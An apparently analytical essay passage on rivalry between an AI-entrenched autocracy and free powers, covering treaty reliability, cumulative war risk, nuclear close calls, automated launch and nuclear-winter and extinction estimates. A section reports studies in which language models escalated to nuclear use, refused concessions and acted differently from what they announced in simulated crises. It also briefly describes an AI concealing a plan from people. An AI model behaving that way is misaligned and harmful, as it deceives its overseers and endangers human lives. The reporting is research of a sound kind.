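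The autocrat would probably find all this harder to accept than the free powers would, because inspectors might learn how to switch off the machines that keep him in power. Building an enforcer from scratch on neutral ground would not expose his systems, but the enforcer would still have to inspect his country to check that he was keeping the agreement.

### A treaty partner who never leaves

Democracies change their minds about treaties. The United States negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran under one president and left it under the next. Ng quotes Trump telling Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but that assurance did not cover their successors. An entrenched AI autocrat could credibly say that he would still be in power in 50 years.

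There is some evidence that entrenchment would make an autocrat's commitments more reliable. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that non-democracies were more likely to break their alliances after a new leader with different supporters took power, while such changes mattered much less in democracies. Entrenchment would remove this cause of broken promises for the autocrat, though not for the free powers.

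Patience also makes cooperation more valuable. Suppose breaking a treaty brings a one-time gain of 5 but ends cooperation worth 1 a year, starting next year. A ruler who values each year 80 percent as much as the one before values the future cooperation at 4, so he breaks the treaty. At 95 percent, he values it at 19 and keeps the treaty. Patience has this effect only if the gain from cheating is limited. If cheating would let him defeat his rivals for good, patience would make it more attractive, because he would place more value on the later years of his victory.

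A permanent ruler may still change. Forty years of unchecked power could make a cautious man paranoid, and Patell and Guest's second obstacle covers changes within one person as well as changes of government. Unchanging aims would help keep the peace only if they were tolerable. Kennan could hope that Soviet leaders would mellow, but the free powers couldn't count on that from a ruler whose AI kept his original goals in place.

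The autocracy would also find it easier than a free country would to cheat on an arms agreement in secret. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built an enormous secret programme to make them. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An automated laboratory would have few people who could defect and reveal its work. In a free country, journalists, courts or opposition politicians might expose a similar programme.

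The autocracy would probably be a better partner than an ordinary dictatorship for agreements that stay in its interest and that outsiders can check from a distance, such as limits on missile silos or rules for avoiding collisions at sea. It would be a worse partner for limits on AI, where so much depends on what happens inside buildings that foreigners can't enter. This might eventually change if a ruler left the state to an AI with fixed goals, because experts could in principle examine those goals, whereas nobody can examine a dictator's mind, but the regime would have to let its enemies study the system that governed it.

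## Does a rivalry with no end date lead to war sooner or later?

An entrenched AI autocracy and its rivals might have to coexist for centuries. Treaties, inspections and hotlines can make war unlikely in any particular year, but even a small yearly risk can add up to a large one over that time.

Looking at nuclear deterrence in general, the political scientist Matthew Rendall argues in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (2007) that a catastrophic war will eventually happen unless the risk steadily falls. He accepts the optimists' claim that nuclear weapons make war between great powers very unlikely. But even the optimists don't say the risk is zero, and many also think states will always compete.

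If the annual war risk is p, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one war is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If the chance of war stays at 2 percent a year, the chance of a war within 80 years is about 80 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is about 63 percent over 1,000 years. Rendall thinks 1 percent a year is a reasonable guess for the Cold War as a whole, and at that rate the chance of war passes 50 percent after 69 years.

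Kenneth Waltz mocked this kind of calculation, pointing out that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called it a "statistical fact" that nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Rendall replies that a few decades of peace are too short to show whether the risk over that time was 40 or 15 percent. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that Russian roulette with a hundred chambers is very different from Russian roulette with six. Rendall answers that the difference matters only to someone who plays a few times.

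This answer understates Nye's point. At an annual risk of 0.01 percent, war would come after 10,000 years on average, and almost any rivalry would have ended by then for some other reason. So the size of the risk matters a great deal. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, considers it closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, which still leaves a wide range. That range includes one in 5,000 a year, at which the chance of war over 1,000 years is only about 18 percent.

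### If the risk keeps falling

War may never come if the annual risk falls fast enough. The physicist Richard Garwin noted that if the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a fifth every year, the total risk over all time is under 5 percent. If the annual risk starts at 1 percent but halves only every 50 years, the total is about 52 percent.

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) shows that the long-run chance of war depends on how the annual risk changes. If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, the cumulative chance of war never reaches 100 percent. If the risk stays constant, or if the yearly percentage reductions shrink at a steady rate, war is certain eventually. Suppose the annual risk starts at 1 percent and falls by 20 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the next, then 5 percent, and so on. It will never fall below about 0.65 percent,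 and the cumulative chance of war will pass 50 percent in little more than a century.

| Annual war risk | Chance of war within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 87% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.1%, constant | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, falling by a fifth every year | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 42% | 52% | 52% |
| 1%, halving every 50 years until it reaches 0.1% | 42% | 77% | 100% |

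Rendall calls Garwin's rate of decline optimistic "even for a liberal". It would make war a thousand times less likely after 31 years. Realists think states will always have reasons to fear each other, so they have no grounds for expecting any steady decline.

Governments also couldn't easily tell whether the risk was falling. Suppose a government thinks its rivalry is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 2 percent annual risk of war, or safe, with a 0.1 percent risk. It would estimate the annual risk at about 1 percent. After 80 years without a war, it should be 82 percent confident that the rivalry is safe, and its estimate should drop to about 0.4 percent, even though the real risk never changed. Waltz was therefore right to count long periods of peace as some evidence of safety, but they don't show that anyone has reduced the risk.

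### Five centuries of war and eight decades of peace

The figure of 2 percent a year reflects the past 500 years, in which great powers have fought each other about twice a century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. They haven't done so since 1945, unless China already counted as a great power when it fought the Americans in Korea. If the annual risk had stayed at 2 percent, the chance of 80 years without such a war would have been only about 20 percent. At 1 percent it would have been 45 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would have been 92 percent. The long peace is therefore evidence for a lower annual risk, but it isn't strong enough to rule out 2 percent.

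The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986. He attributed it partly to nuclear weapons, spy satellites and the relative simplicity of a world with two superpowers. In 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that the long peace was part of a much older decline in nearly every kind of violence.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the long peace since the Second World War could be luck. He took the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, kept their dates, and repeatedly gave them new death tolls drawn at random from the historical ones. Ten large wars, meaning those in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. But about 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a lull at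 least as long and as quiet as the real one. If large wars continue at the slower postwar rate, it will take about another century to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard. If nothing has changed, there is a 43 percent chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War in any 100 years.

Other statisticians studied nearly the same wars and did find a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) examined battle deaths in 95 wars from 1816 to 2007. According to Apollon, a University of Oslo research magazine, their best guess is that wars became less deadly around the time of the Korean War. They can't exclude 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War as the turning point, but Hjort says the difference between before and after is clear.

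These results conflict less than they seem to. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so a test can easily miss a real change, and Clauset says only that any change can't have been dramatic. He added in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus that a model that included who fought whom and why might detect a change after fewer years of peace.

The case for a decline in war is stronger if researchers divide battle deaths by the world's population, which has grown enormously. Clauset objects that this assumes a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller wanted to count wars relative to the number of pairs of countries that could realistically fight each other. He thought the absence of great-power war since 1945 could be chance.

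Even if a decline in major war were proven, it might not carry over to a world divided by an AI autocracy. 80,000 Hours lists four possible reasons why major war may have become less likely: nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, growth and trade, and international institutions. One side would be a dictatorship, automation might leave the two sides with little need to trade, and the autocrat might ignore institutions he couldn't control. Only deterrence would clearly still be working. Deterrence might also make wars rarer but deadlier, in which case both sides of the statistical dispute could be partly right.

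### Forecasts

80,000 Hours puts the chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. A separate calculation on the same page, which adjusts the historical rate for a possible decline, gives a 45 percent chance of a major great-power war by 2100. Spread evenly, these estimates are about 1.3 and 0.8 percent a year.

The page also lists forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, but these are more than three years old. In March 2023, its users gave a 20 percent chance of a third world war with more than 10 million deaths before 2050, and an 11 percent chance of a global thermonuclear war by 2070. In June 2023, they gave a 17 percent chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035. Their median estimate for the next great-power war was 2048, but under that question's broad definition, even a limited fight over territory with 250 casualties between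 any two of the ten biggest military spenders could count.

These numbers all describe the present world, in which the leading dictators are mortal and could still lose power. They support an estimate of around 1 percent for the annual risk of great-power war today. But the forecasters were probably looking at the same historical rate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Close calls

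On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane on a mission to the Arctic strayed into Soviet airspace because its pilot made a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot realised his mistake and left Soviet airspace before the fighters met. President Kennedy estimated the risk of war during the crisis at between one in three and one in two.

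Some false alarms have come from machines. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the report was false. In January 1995, when relations were good, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated the briefcase that President Yeltsin would have used to order a launch. Rendall cites the 1995 case as evidence of some risk on any day.

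Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used American data on false alarms to estimate the danger if each side planned to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. They concluded that about half of all lengthy crises would produce a false alarm serious enough to trigger a nuclear strike. The figure is forty years old, and 80,000 Hours says technical false alarms have become less frequent as monitoring systems have improved.

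Close calls are hard to turn into a probability. Suppose there have been ten incidents as serious as these since 1945. If each had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war was 40 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it was a little under 10 percent. People who think Petrov saved the world will prefer the higher figure, while those who think his superiors would have spotted the error anyway will prefer the lower one.

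### Learning, forgetting and automatic launch

Both sides could learn from incidents like these and improve their warning systems, give leaders more time to decide, and agree on rules for planes and ships that meet by accident. If the balance of power also stopped shifting, one of the main motives for a deliberate attack would disappear. But some of this progress might not last, because a new kind of weapon can bring new kinds of accident, and AI could produce new weapons every few years.

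People also forget past dangers. In a 2019 survey cited by Rendall, about a quarter of young Russians couldn't name a single use of nuclear weapons. He compares this complacency to that of NASA officials, who worried less about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, until *Challenger* exploded. An immortal ruler would at least remember his own close calls, while the free powers would regularly elect leaders who had never lived through one.

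Automation may be the biggest uncertainty. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could help launch its missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. By most accounts, it still required a few officers to act. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Its list omits Israel and North Korea.

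An autocrat who feared a surprise attack might find automatic retaliation attractive. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because nobody can lose their nerve. For the same reason, retaliation triggered by a false alarm is harder to stop.

The effect on the long-run risk depends on how often the machine would launch by mistake. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and human officers would launch after 1 percent of them. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of war, which means a 39 percent chance of an accidental war over 500 years. A machine that launched after 0.1 percent of false alarms would reduce this chance to about 5 percent, while one that launched after 5 percent of them would raise it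 to 92 percent. Nobody could be sure beforehand which kind of machine they had built, because there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks to test it on.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have begun to examine how today's AI systems behave in simulated crises. Jensen and colleagues at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 multiple-choice scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger. They posed every version five times to each of eight language models, collecting about 380,000 answers.

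In the escalation scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons more than 2 percent of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions, and for 24 percent it switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that this difference isn't necessarily bias, since some countries do rely more on nuclear threats. They also have no human answers to compare with the models'.

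Payne found far more nuclear use in a different kind of test. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of random accidents built into the simulation. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

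The rules help explain why Payne's results look so much worse. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so escalating was often a good way to win. The models also had many turns in which to provoke each other, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision. Twenty-one games are too few for precise percentages, and the developers have since released stronger models. An autocrat would train his own systems to serve his aims, so they might behave differently.

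In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. A government that believed its rival was months from a decisive breakthrough would face a similar deadline.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the effect of an end date more directly. Two copies of a model chose in each round whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best result for a player was attacking while the other did nothing, the second best was peace, the third was a mutual attack, and the worst was being attacked while doing nothing. Four models played each version 20 times.

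| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know when the game will end | 65% |
| Two players who know it will last ten rounds | 100% |
| Three players who don't know when it will end | 81.3% |
| Two players who don't know when it will end but can exchange messages | 42.5% |

In game theory, when two rivals know which round will be their last, each does better by attacking in that round because it has no future cooperation to lose. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A rivalry with no end date has no last round from which this reasoning can start. In this respect, the permanence of an AI autocracy could help to keep the peace.

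When the players didn't know how long the game would last, almost all of the wars began in the first round, and pairs that survived it nearly always stayed at peace for the other nine. The risk of war was very high at first and then almost zero, whereas it stays constant in the simplest version of Rendall's argument. A divided world might follow the same pattern if the early years of AI are the most dangerous. But Chupilkin's game had no shifts in power or accidents, and it lasted only ten rounds.

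The result for three players seems to contradict Dale Copeland's view that a declining state is less likely to start a war when it faces several great powers. This may be partly because each additional player is another potential attacker. If two equally aggressive players choose independently and there is a 65 percent chance that at least one attacks, adding a third such player raises the chance to 79 percent.

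### Containment without an ending

American strategy in the Cold War needed deterrence to work only for a limited time. George Kennan expected containment to last until Soviet power broke up or mellowed, and the reasons he gave in a 1947 article for *Foreign Affairs* were mostly about people. Soviet citizens were exhausted and disillusioned. Nobody knew how the Communist Party would choose a successor to Stalin, and rivals for the job might turn to younger members for support and split the party. Kennan wrote that if the party lost its unity, the Soviet Union could change overnight from one of the strongest countries in the world to one of the weakest. He imagined the West holding firm for ten or fifteen years, but the Soviet Union did not break up until 1991, forty-four years after the article.

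The change finally came with a new leader. Three elderly Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the party then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. Rendall attributes Gorbachev's dramatic offers to the West partly to economic problems and partly to a deep fear of nuclear war. Gorbachev was willing to change the system that had chosen him, and the Soviet Union dissolved within seven years of his selection.

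An entrenched AI autocracy would have closed most of these routes. This greatly increases the importance of the annual war risk, because war and peaceful change are in a kind of race. If war has an annual chance p and a peaceful end to the rivalry has an annual chance q, the chance that war comes first is roughly

p ÷ (p + q).

Suppose the annual risk of war is 1 percent, and the hostile regime has a 2.5 percent chance each year of changing enough to end the rivalry. War then comes first about 29 percent of the time. If entrenchment cuts the annual chance of such a change to 0.1 percent, war comes first about 91 percent of the time. Containing an entrenched regime would therefore probably end in war, even if the annual risk stayed at its Cold War level.

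The Cold War is still a somewhat useful precedent, because it showed that two hostile nuclear powers can avoid a direct war for more than forty years. A great deal can change in that time. The regime might also become less aggressive abroad without falling, as Mao's China did.

A permanent ruler might fear nuclear war even more than Gorbachev did. Rendall argues that nuclear deterrence exploits future generations, because people alive now enjoy the peace and their descendants will suffer the war. An immortal autocrat would live through both. At an annual risk of 0.5 percent, a president who serves for eight years has about a 4 percent chance of facing a war in office, while a ruler who expects to reign for 1,000 years has a 99 percent chance. He would therefore have more reason than any elected leader to build better warning systems and negotiate lasting agreements, but also to try to win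 the rivalry outright if he thought he could do so safely.

The rivalry could end in other ways too. Rendall hopes there will be enough time for nuclear weapons to become obsolete, or for stable peace to spread as it has in Western Europe, where war between old enemies such as France and Germany is now hard to imagine. That example is only partly reassuring here, because Germany became a democracy first. The free powers might also come to accept the autocracy or give in to it. If these endings together had a 1 percent chance each year, and regime change and war each had a 0.1 percent chance, war would come first only about 8 percent of the time. The peaceful endings in that calculation include some victories for the autocrat.

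## Would the war be a worse catastrophe than the autocracy?

A long rivalry might well end in war, but the free powers would still have to choose between starting the war, surrendering to avoid it, and keeping the peace for as long as they can. Their choice depends partly on what the war would destroy. It could kill billions and still leave enough survivors to rebuild. It could cause a collapse, in which the survivors can no longer run the farms, power grids and hospitals of an industrial society. Or it could kill everyone. Only extinction, or a collapse without recovery, would be an existential catastrophe.

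No past war came close to killing half the world. According to 80,000 Hours, the Second World War killed about 66 million people, roughly 3 percent of the world's population, and Genghis Khan's conquests killed nearly 10 percent over two decades. Modern weapons might kill 10 percent within hours.

### Fire and famine

Nuclear explosions kill people near the targets through blast, burns and radiation, but the smoke from burning cities may be a greater danger. If soot rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can stay there for years. It blocks sunlight and causes a nuclear winter, in which the land cools and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

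Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in 2022 by combining models of the climate, crops and fisheries. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite their headline figures of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These are three of the scenarios, for a world of 6.7 billion people:

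| War | Weapons used | Deaths from the explosions | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small weapons | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger weapons | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These estimates assume that countries stop trading food. If the survivors instead shared all food equally, ate the crops that now feed livestock and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even after the larger war between India and Pakistan. After the largest war, crop production would fall by about 90 percent, and there would be too little food for everyone, however it was shared. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes research on "resilient foods" that could replace some of the lost harvest.

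Even a limited nuclear war might do great damage without causing a severe nuclear winter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that such a war could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from the explosions, because people have built these systems for efficiency rather than resilience.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

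American scientists disagree about whether soot from a regional nuclear war would cause a global nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' studies of such a war. Mills and colleagues, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research and two universities, concluded that it would cause a nuclear winter, while Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that it would not. The groups made different assumptions about the soot and about the kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city.

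The Los Alamos group simulated the whole sequence from the fireball to the global climate in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. Alan Robock and others objected that the simulated city contained too little to burn, the wind was too strong, and the simulation was too short. The simulation also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which lifts smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos group answered the first objection with new simulations using different amounts of fuel, and said that its wind of 2.4 metres a second was slow enough for a firestorm. It accepted that the condensation problem needed more work. This may be the most serious problem, because smoke rose much higher in later simulations that included moisture.

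The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no simulations. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how cities would burn, how much soot the fires would make, and how people would respond. The committee also thought the wars in many earlier studies were too large. It expected countries to use about half their weapons, and its largest scenario had 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia and colleagues' largest war.

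However, a world divided between an AI autocracy and rival powers might have much bigger nuclear arsenals than today's. The United States and the Soviet Union went from a few hundred warheads in 1950 to more than 60,000 in 1986 without automated factories.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly don't. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in nuclear weapons remaining usable. This interest is a reason to check their work carefully, but it isn't evidence about how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

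*The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture Brian Toon gave in October 2026, reports that estimates of the deaths from a nuclear war currently range from none to everyone on Earth. Toon, who worked with Xia on the famine estimates, thinks that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions.

The risk of nuclear winter would also affect the decision to go to war. Some scientists speak of "self-assured destruction", meaning that even a perfect first strike could starve the country that launched it. The danger depends on the targets, because an attack on missile silos and submarines would probably make less soot than an attack on cities. It might also frighten an entrenched AI autocrat less than a free government, because his automated state could survive a famine that killed most of his subjects. He would have more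 reason to fear a famine if he cared about his subjects or wanted people to rule over.

### Would the survivors recover?

Recovery would take much longer than it did after 1945. The United States spent $150 billion in today's money helping Western Europe rebuild, and reconstruction worldwide cost trillions. A much larger war would destroy more and leave fewer rich countries able to help. In 80,000 Hours' page on great-power conflict, Stephen Clare guesses that humanity would eventually rebuild an industrial civilisation, but says that nobody knows this for sure. During the recovery, a pandemic or another war could wipe out a population that would have survived it without the damage from the first war.

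In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND writes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. His team concluded that an AI probably couldn't wipe out humanity with the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. People live in too many places to bomb them all, the fires would make less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to make all farmland radioactive.

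Forecasters also think a nuclear war is much more likely to cause mass death than extinction. *How bad could a war get*, by Clare and Rani Martin, cites a forecast that a war with at least 1,000 nuclear detonations would have a 45 percent chance of killing more than 4 billion people. A similar forecast put the chance of extinction at 2 percent. Clare and Martin think the 45 percent figure is too high, and few people contributed to that forecast.

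### Could a war kill everyone?

Bear Braumoeller, who doubted that war was in decline, tried to use the wars of the past two centuries to estimate how likely a war is to cause human extinction. The model in his book *Only the Dead* gives any war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of doing so. With 50 wars in the next 100 years, that would mean a 1.5 percent chance of extinction.

Braumoeller's estimate assumes that battle deaths follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much less rare than they would be on a bell curve. If the chance of a war with exactly x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), then the chance that a war as large as the Second World War would grow to 8 billion battle deaths is

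(17 million ÷ 8 billion)^(α − 1),

because the Second World War had about 17 million. Clare and Martin found published estimates of α from 1.35 to 1.74. The chance is about 12 percent at the lower value and 1 percent at the higher one, so a modest disagreement about past wars makes a large difference to the estimated risk of extinction.

There are good reasons to think the figure of 1 in 3,300 is too low. It comes partly from wars fought with horses and cannons, and it counts only battle deaths, although large wars also kill many civilians. It could also be too high, because no war has come close to killing everyone, governments would have a huge incentive to stop before that point, and fighting might be impossible to organise once 90 percent of people were dead. The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky have suggested that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts because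 they are so complicated to run and the public demands peace as more people join the fighting. Both limits might be weaker if AI ran the war for a ruler who could ignore his public.

Curves other than a power law also fit the data. Vasco, in *Can a war cause human extinction*, fitted 111 kinds of distribution to the yearly share of the world's population killed in wars. The power law gave an extinction risk of about 0.012 percent a year, while a closely related distribution fitted the data equally well and gave a risk of zero. The median across all the distributions was about 1 in 16 trillion a year. Clare conceded that his own earlier estimates, which relied on Braumoeller's model, were too high, but he found it hard to believe that a world with nuclear weapons and bioweapons was that safe. Vasco replied that the number was only a starting point and did not yet take such evidence into account.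 No past war was fought with engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so the weapons likely to be used are probably better evidence of the risk than a curve fitted to past wars.

### Pathogens and machines

Biological weapons are more likely than nuclear weapons to kill everyone because pathogens can spread to people nobody targeted. Even so, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would try to keep them out. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report widely differing estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 30 over the next century.

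AI might make biological weapons easier to build. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety tests rely too much on the assumption that building these weapons takes practical skills that people can't learn from text. A great power could hire people with those skills, so in a war between great powers AI would matter more for inventing new pathogens. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. They warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not be able to stop these bacteria.

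A government has a reason not to release a contagious disease, since the disease could spread back and kill the government's own people. That reason is weaker if the government has a vaccine or is about to lose everything. An entrenched AI autocracy might be better than a free country at vaccinating and isolating its population in secret, and its machines wouldn't fall ill.

AI-controlled weapons might also prolong a war. Automated factories and drones could keep operating after both governments had fallen, although they would need energy, repairs and standing orders to attack. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could kill everyone only if it had that goal, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, could get human help without revealing its plan, and could keep going without people. A war could create some of these conditions, because armies would have built self-sufficient weapons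 and hidden them from inspectors.

Clare's best guess is that war has a 0.05 to 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. About half of this is the risk of extinction, which he puts at 0.025 to 1 percent. For the low end, he assumes that nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI, future weapons and conventional war each add about 0.005 percentage points. The other half is the risk of lasting damage to civilisation's direction, which he assumes is about as likely as extinction because he has no better way to estimate it.

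These figures allow for the possibility that no great-power war happens. If there is a 50 percent chance of such a war, and war accounts for all of the risk they measure, then a war would have about a 0.1 to 4 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A war fought with much better AI than today's could be more dangerous. But anyone who treats great-power war as almost the same as extinction needs an argument that these estimates are far too low.

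### The harm that rivalry does without a war

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk factor by comparing the total risk at different levels of that factor. The effect of great-power rivalry, for example, is how much lower the chance of existential catastrophe would be if the great powers got along as well as they realistically could. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six, and guesses that about a tenth of it would disappear if people knew that the great powers wouldn't go to war in that time. By these estimates, the threat of such a war accounts for more than one percentage point of existential risk, though most of that risk would come from other things, such as AI.

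Clare imagines a "tension metre" that measures hostility between the great powers. High tension makes other disasters more likely even without a war. The Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme, for example, accidentally released pathogens that killed dozens of people. Tension also hinders cooperation. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States over Taiwan, and Russia reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the treaty banning biological weapons.

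In a divided world, the greatest indirect danger might be a loss of control over AI. A government that feared its rival might skip months of safety tests to deploy a new system first. War would increase the pressure to skip tests, because a losing side would have little reason to wait for results that might arrive after its defeat. Permanent rivalry would create this pressure for much longer than one war. However, war might also slow AI development by destroying the chip factories that both sides needed.

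War could also leave the autocracy in control of the world. Clare notes that a victorious authoritarian state might use digital surveillance to make its power permanent everywhere. The autocracy might not have to win on the battlefield. Suppose both sides lost most of their people and half of their factories. The free countries would have to feed refugees, restore elections and persuade frightened citizens to keep cooperating, while an automated autocracy might only need to repair its machines. It could be the stronger side ten years later. This scenario is speculative, since the machines would depend on power stations and chip plants that are easy to destroy.

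The Second World War shows that war can also improve the world's direction. Most of the world was autocratic before it, and the Allied victory led to a wave of new democracies. But it also left Stalin in control of half of Europe, and the Allies could not have known at the start how the war would turn out.

### Better red than dead

People in the West had a similar argument during the Cold War, when some opponents of nuclear weapons used the slogan "better red than dead". In 1958 Bertrand Russell said that if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable plan for disarmament, he would favour disarming anyway, even if that led to communist rule. A decade earlier he had wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war. His change of mind is easier to understand given that a war in 1948 could not have ended humanity, but by 1958 both sides had hydrogen bombs and Russell thought that a war might. He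 expected communist tyranny to soften or end eventually, while extinction would be permanent.

The American philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist, answered Russell in *The New Leader*, a political magazine. Hook did not think survival justified every concession. He also thought Russell's advice was dangerous, because Soviet leaders who believed the West would surrender would demand more. He argued that a West clearly willing to fight would probably never have to choose between communism and death.

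The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom the Nazis had forced out of his university post, considered the same choice in a 1958 book, translated as *The Future of Mankind*. He wrote that the bomb threatened life itself and that totalitarian rule threatened everything that makes life worth living. He refused to assume that the bomb must always be the worse threat, so he thought free people might be justified in risking everything. But he did not want them to accept the choice as permanent, and he called for a moral and political change that would remove both threats.

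Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher, gave the argument a more exact form in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Keeping nuclear weapons carried a small chance of a huge disaster, while giving them up carried a larger chance of a lesser one, Soviet domination. If people could measure the chances and the harms, they could multiply each chance by its harm and compare the results. Kavka thought they couldn't, and proposed that in some such cases it is rational to choose whatever makes a disaster of either kind least likely. He believed this favoured keeping the weapons. The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued for giving them up, because a nuclear war would be so much worse than Soviet domination.

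Kavka's rule makes most sense if the two disasters are about equally bad. If one is a thousand times worse, a small chance of it may matter more than a large chance of the other. The Cold War argument therefore depended heavily on how long communist rule would last.

### When tyranny may not end

Rendall thinks that people who defended nuclear deterrence as protection against tyranny ignored this question of time. If the Soviet Union had conquered the United States, communist rule might have lasted only a few decades, but the damage from a nuclear war could have been permanent. He compares risking such a war to Athens and Sparta risking much of the planet over their rivalry. Few people today would think the risk had been worthwhile, whichever city they preferred.

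Suppose that humanity could otherwise have 100,000 good years ahead of it, and that years under a world tyranny are worth nothing. Under a tyranny that lasted 70 years, humanity would lose 0.07 percent of that future, so accepting it would be better than running even a 1 percent risk of extinction. If AI cut the regime's chance of collapse to 0.1 percent a year, the regime would last about 1,000 years on average. The expected loss would then be about 1 percent of the future, the same as from a 1 percent risk of extinction. If the regime never ended, the loss would be as great as from extinction.

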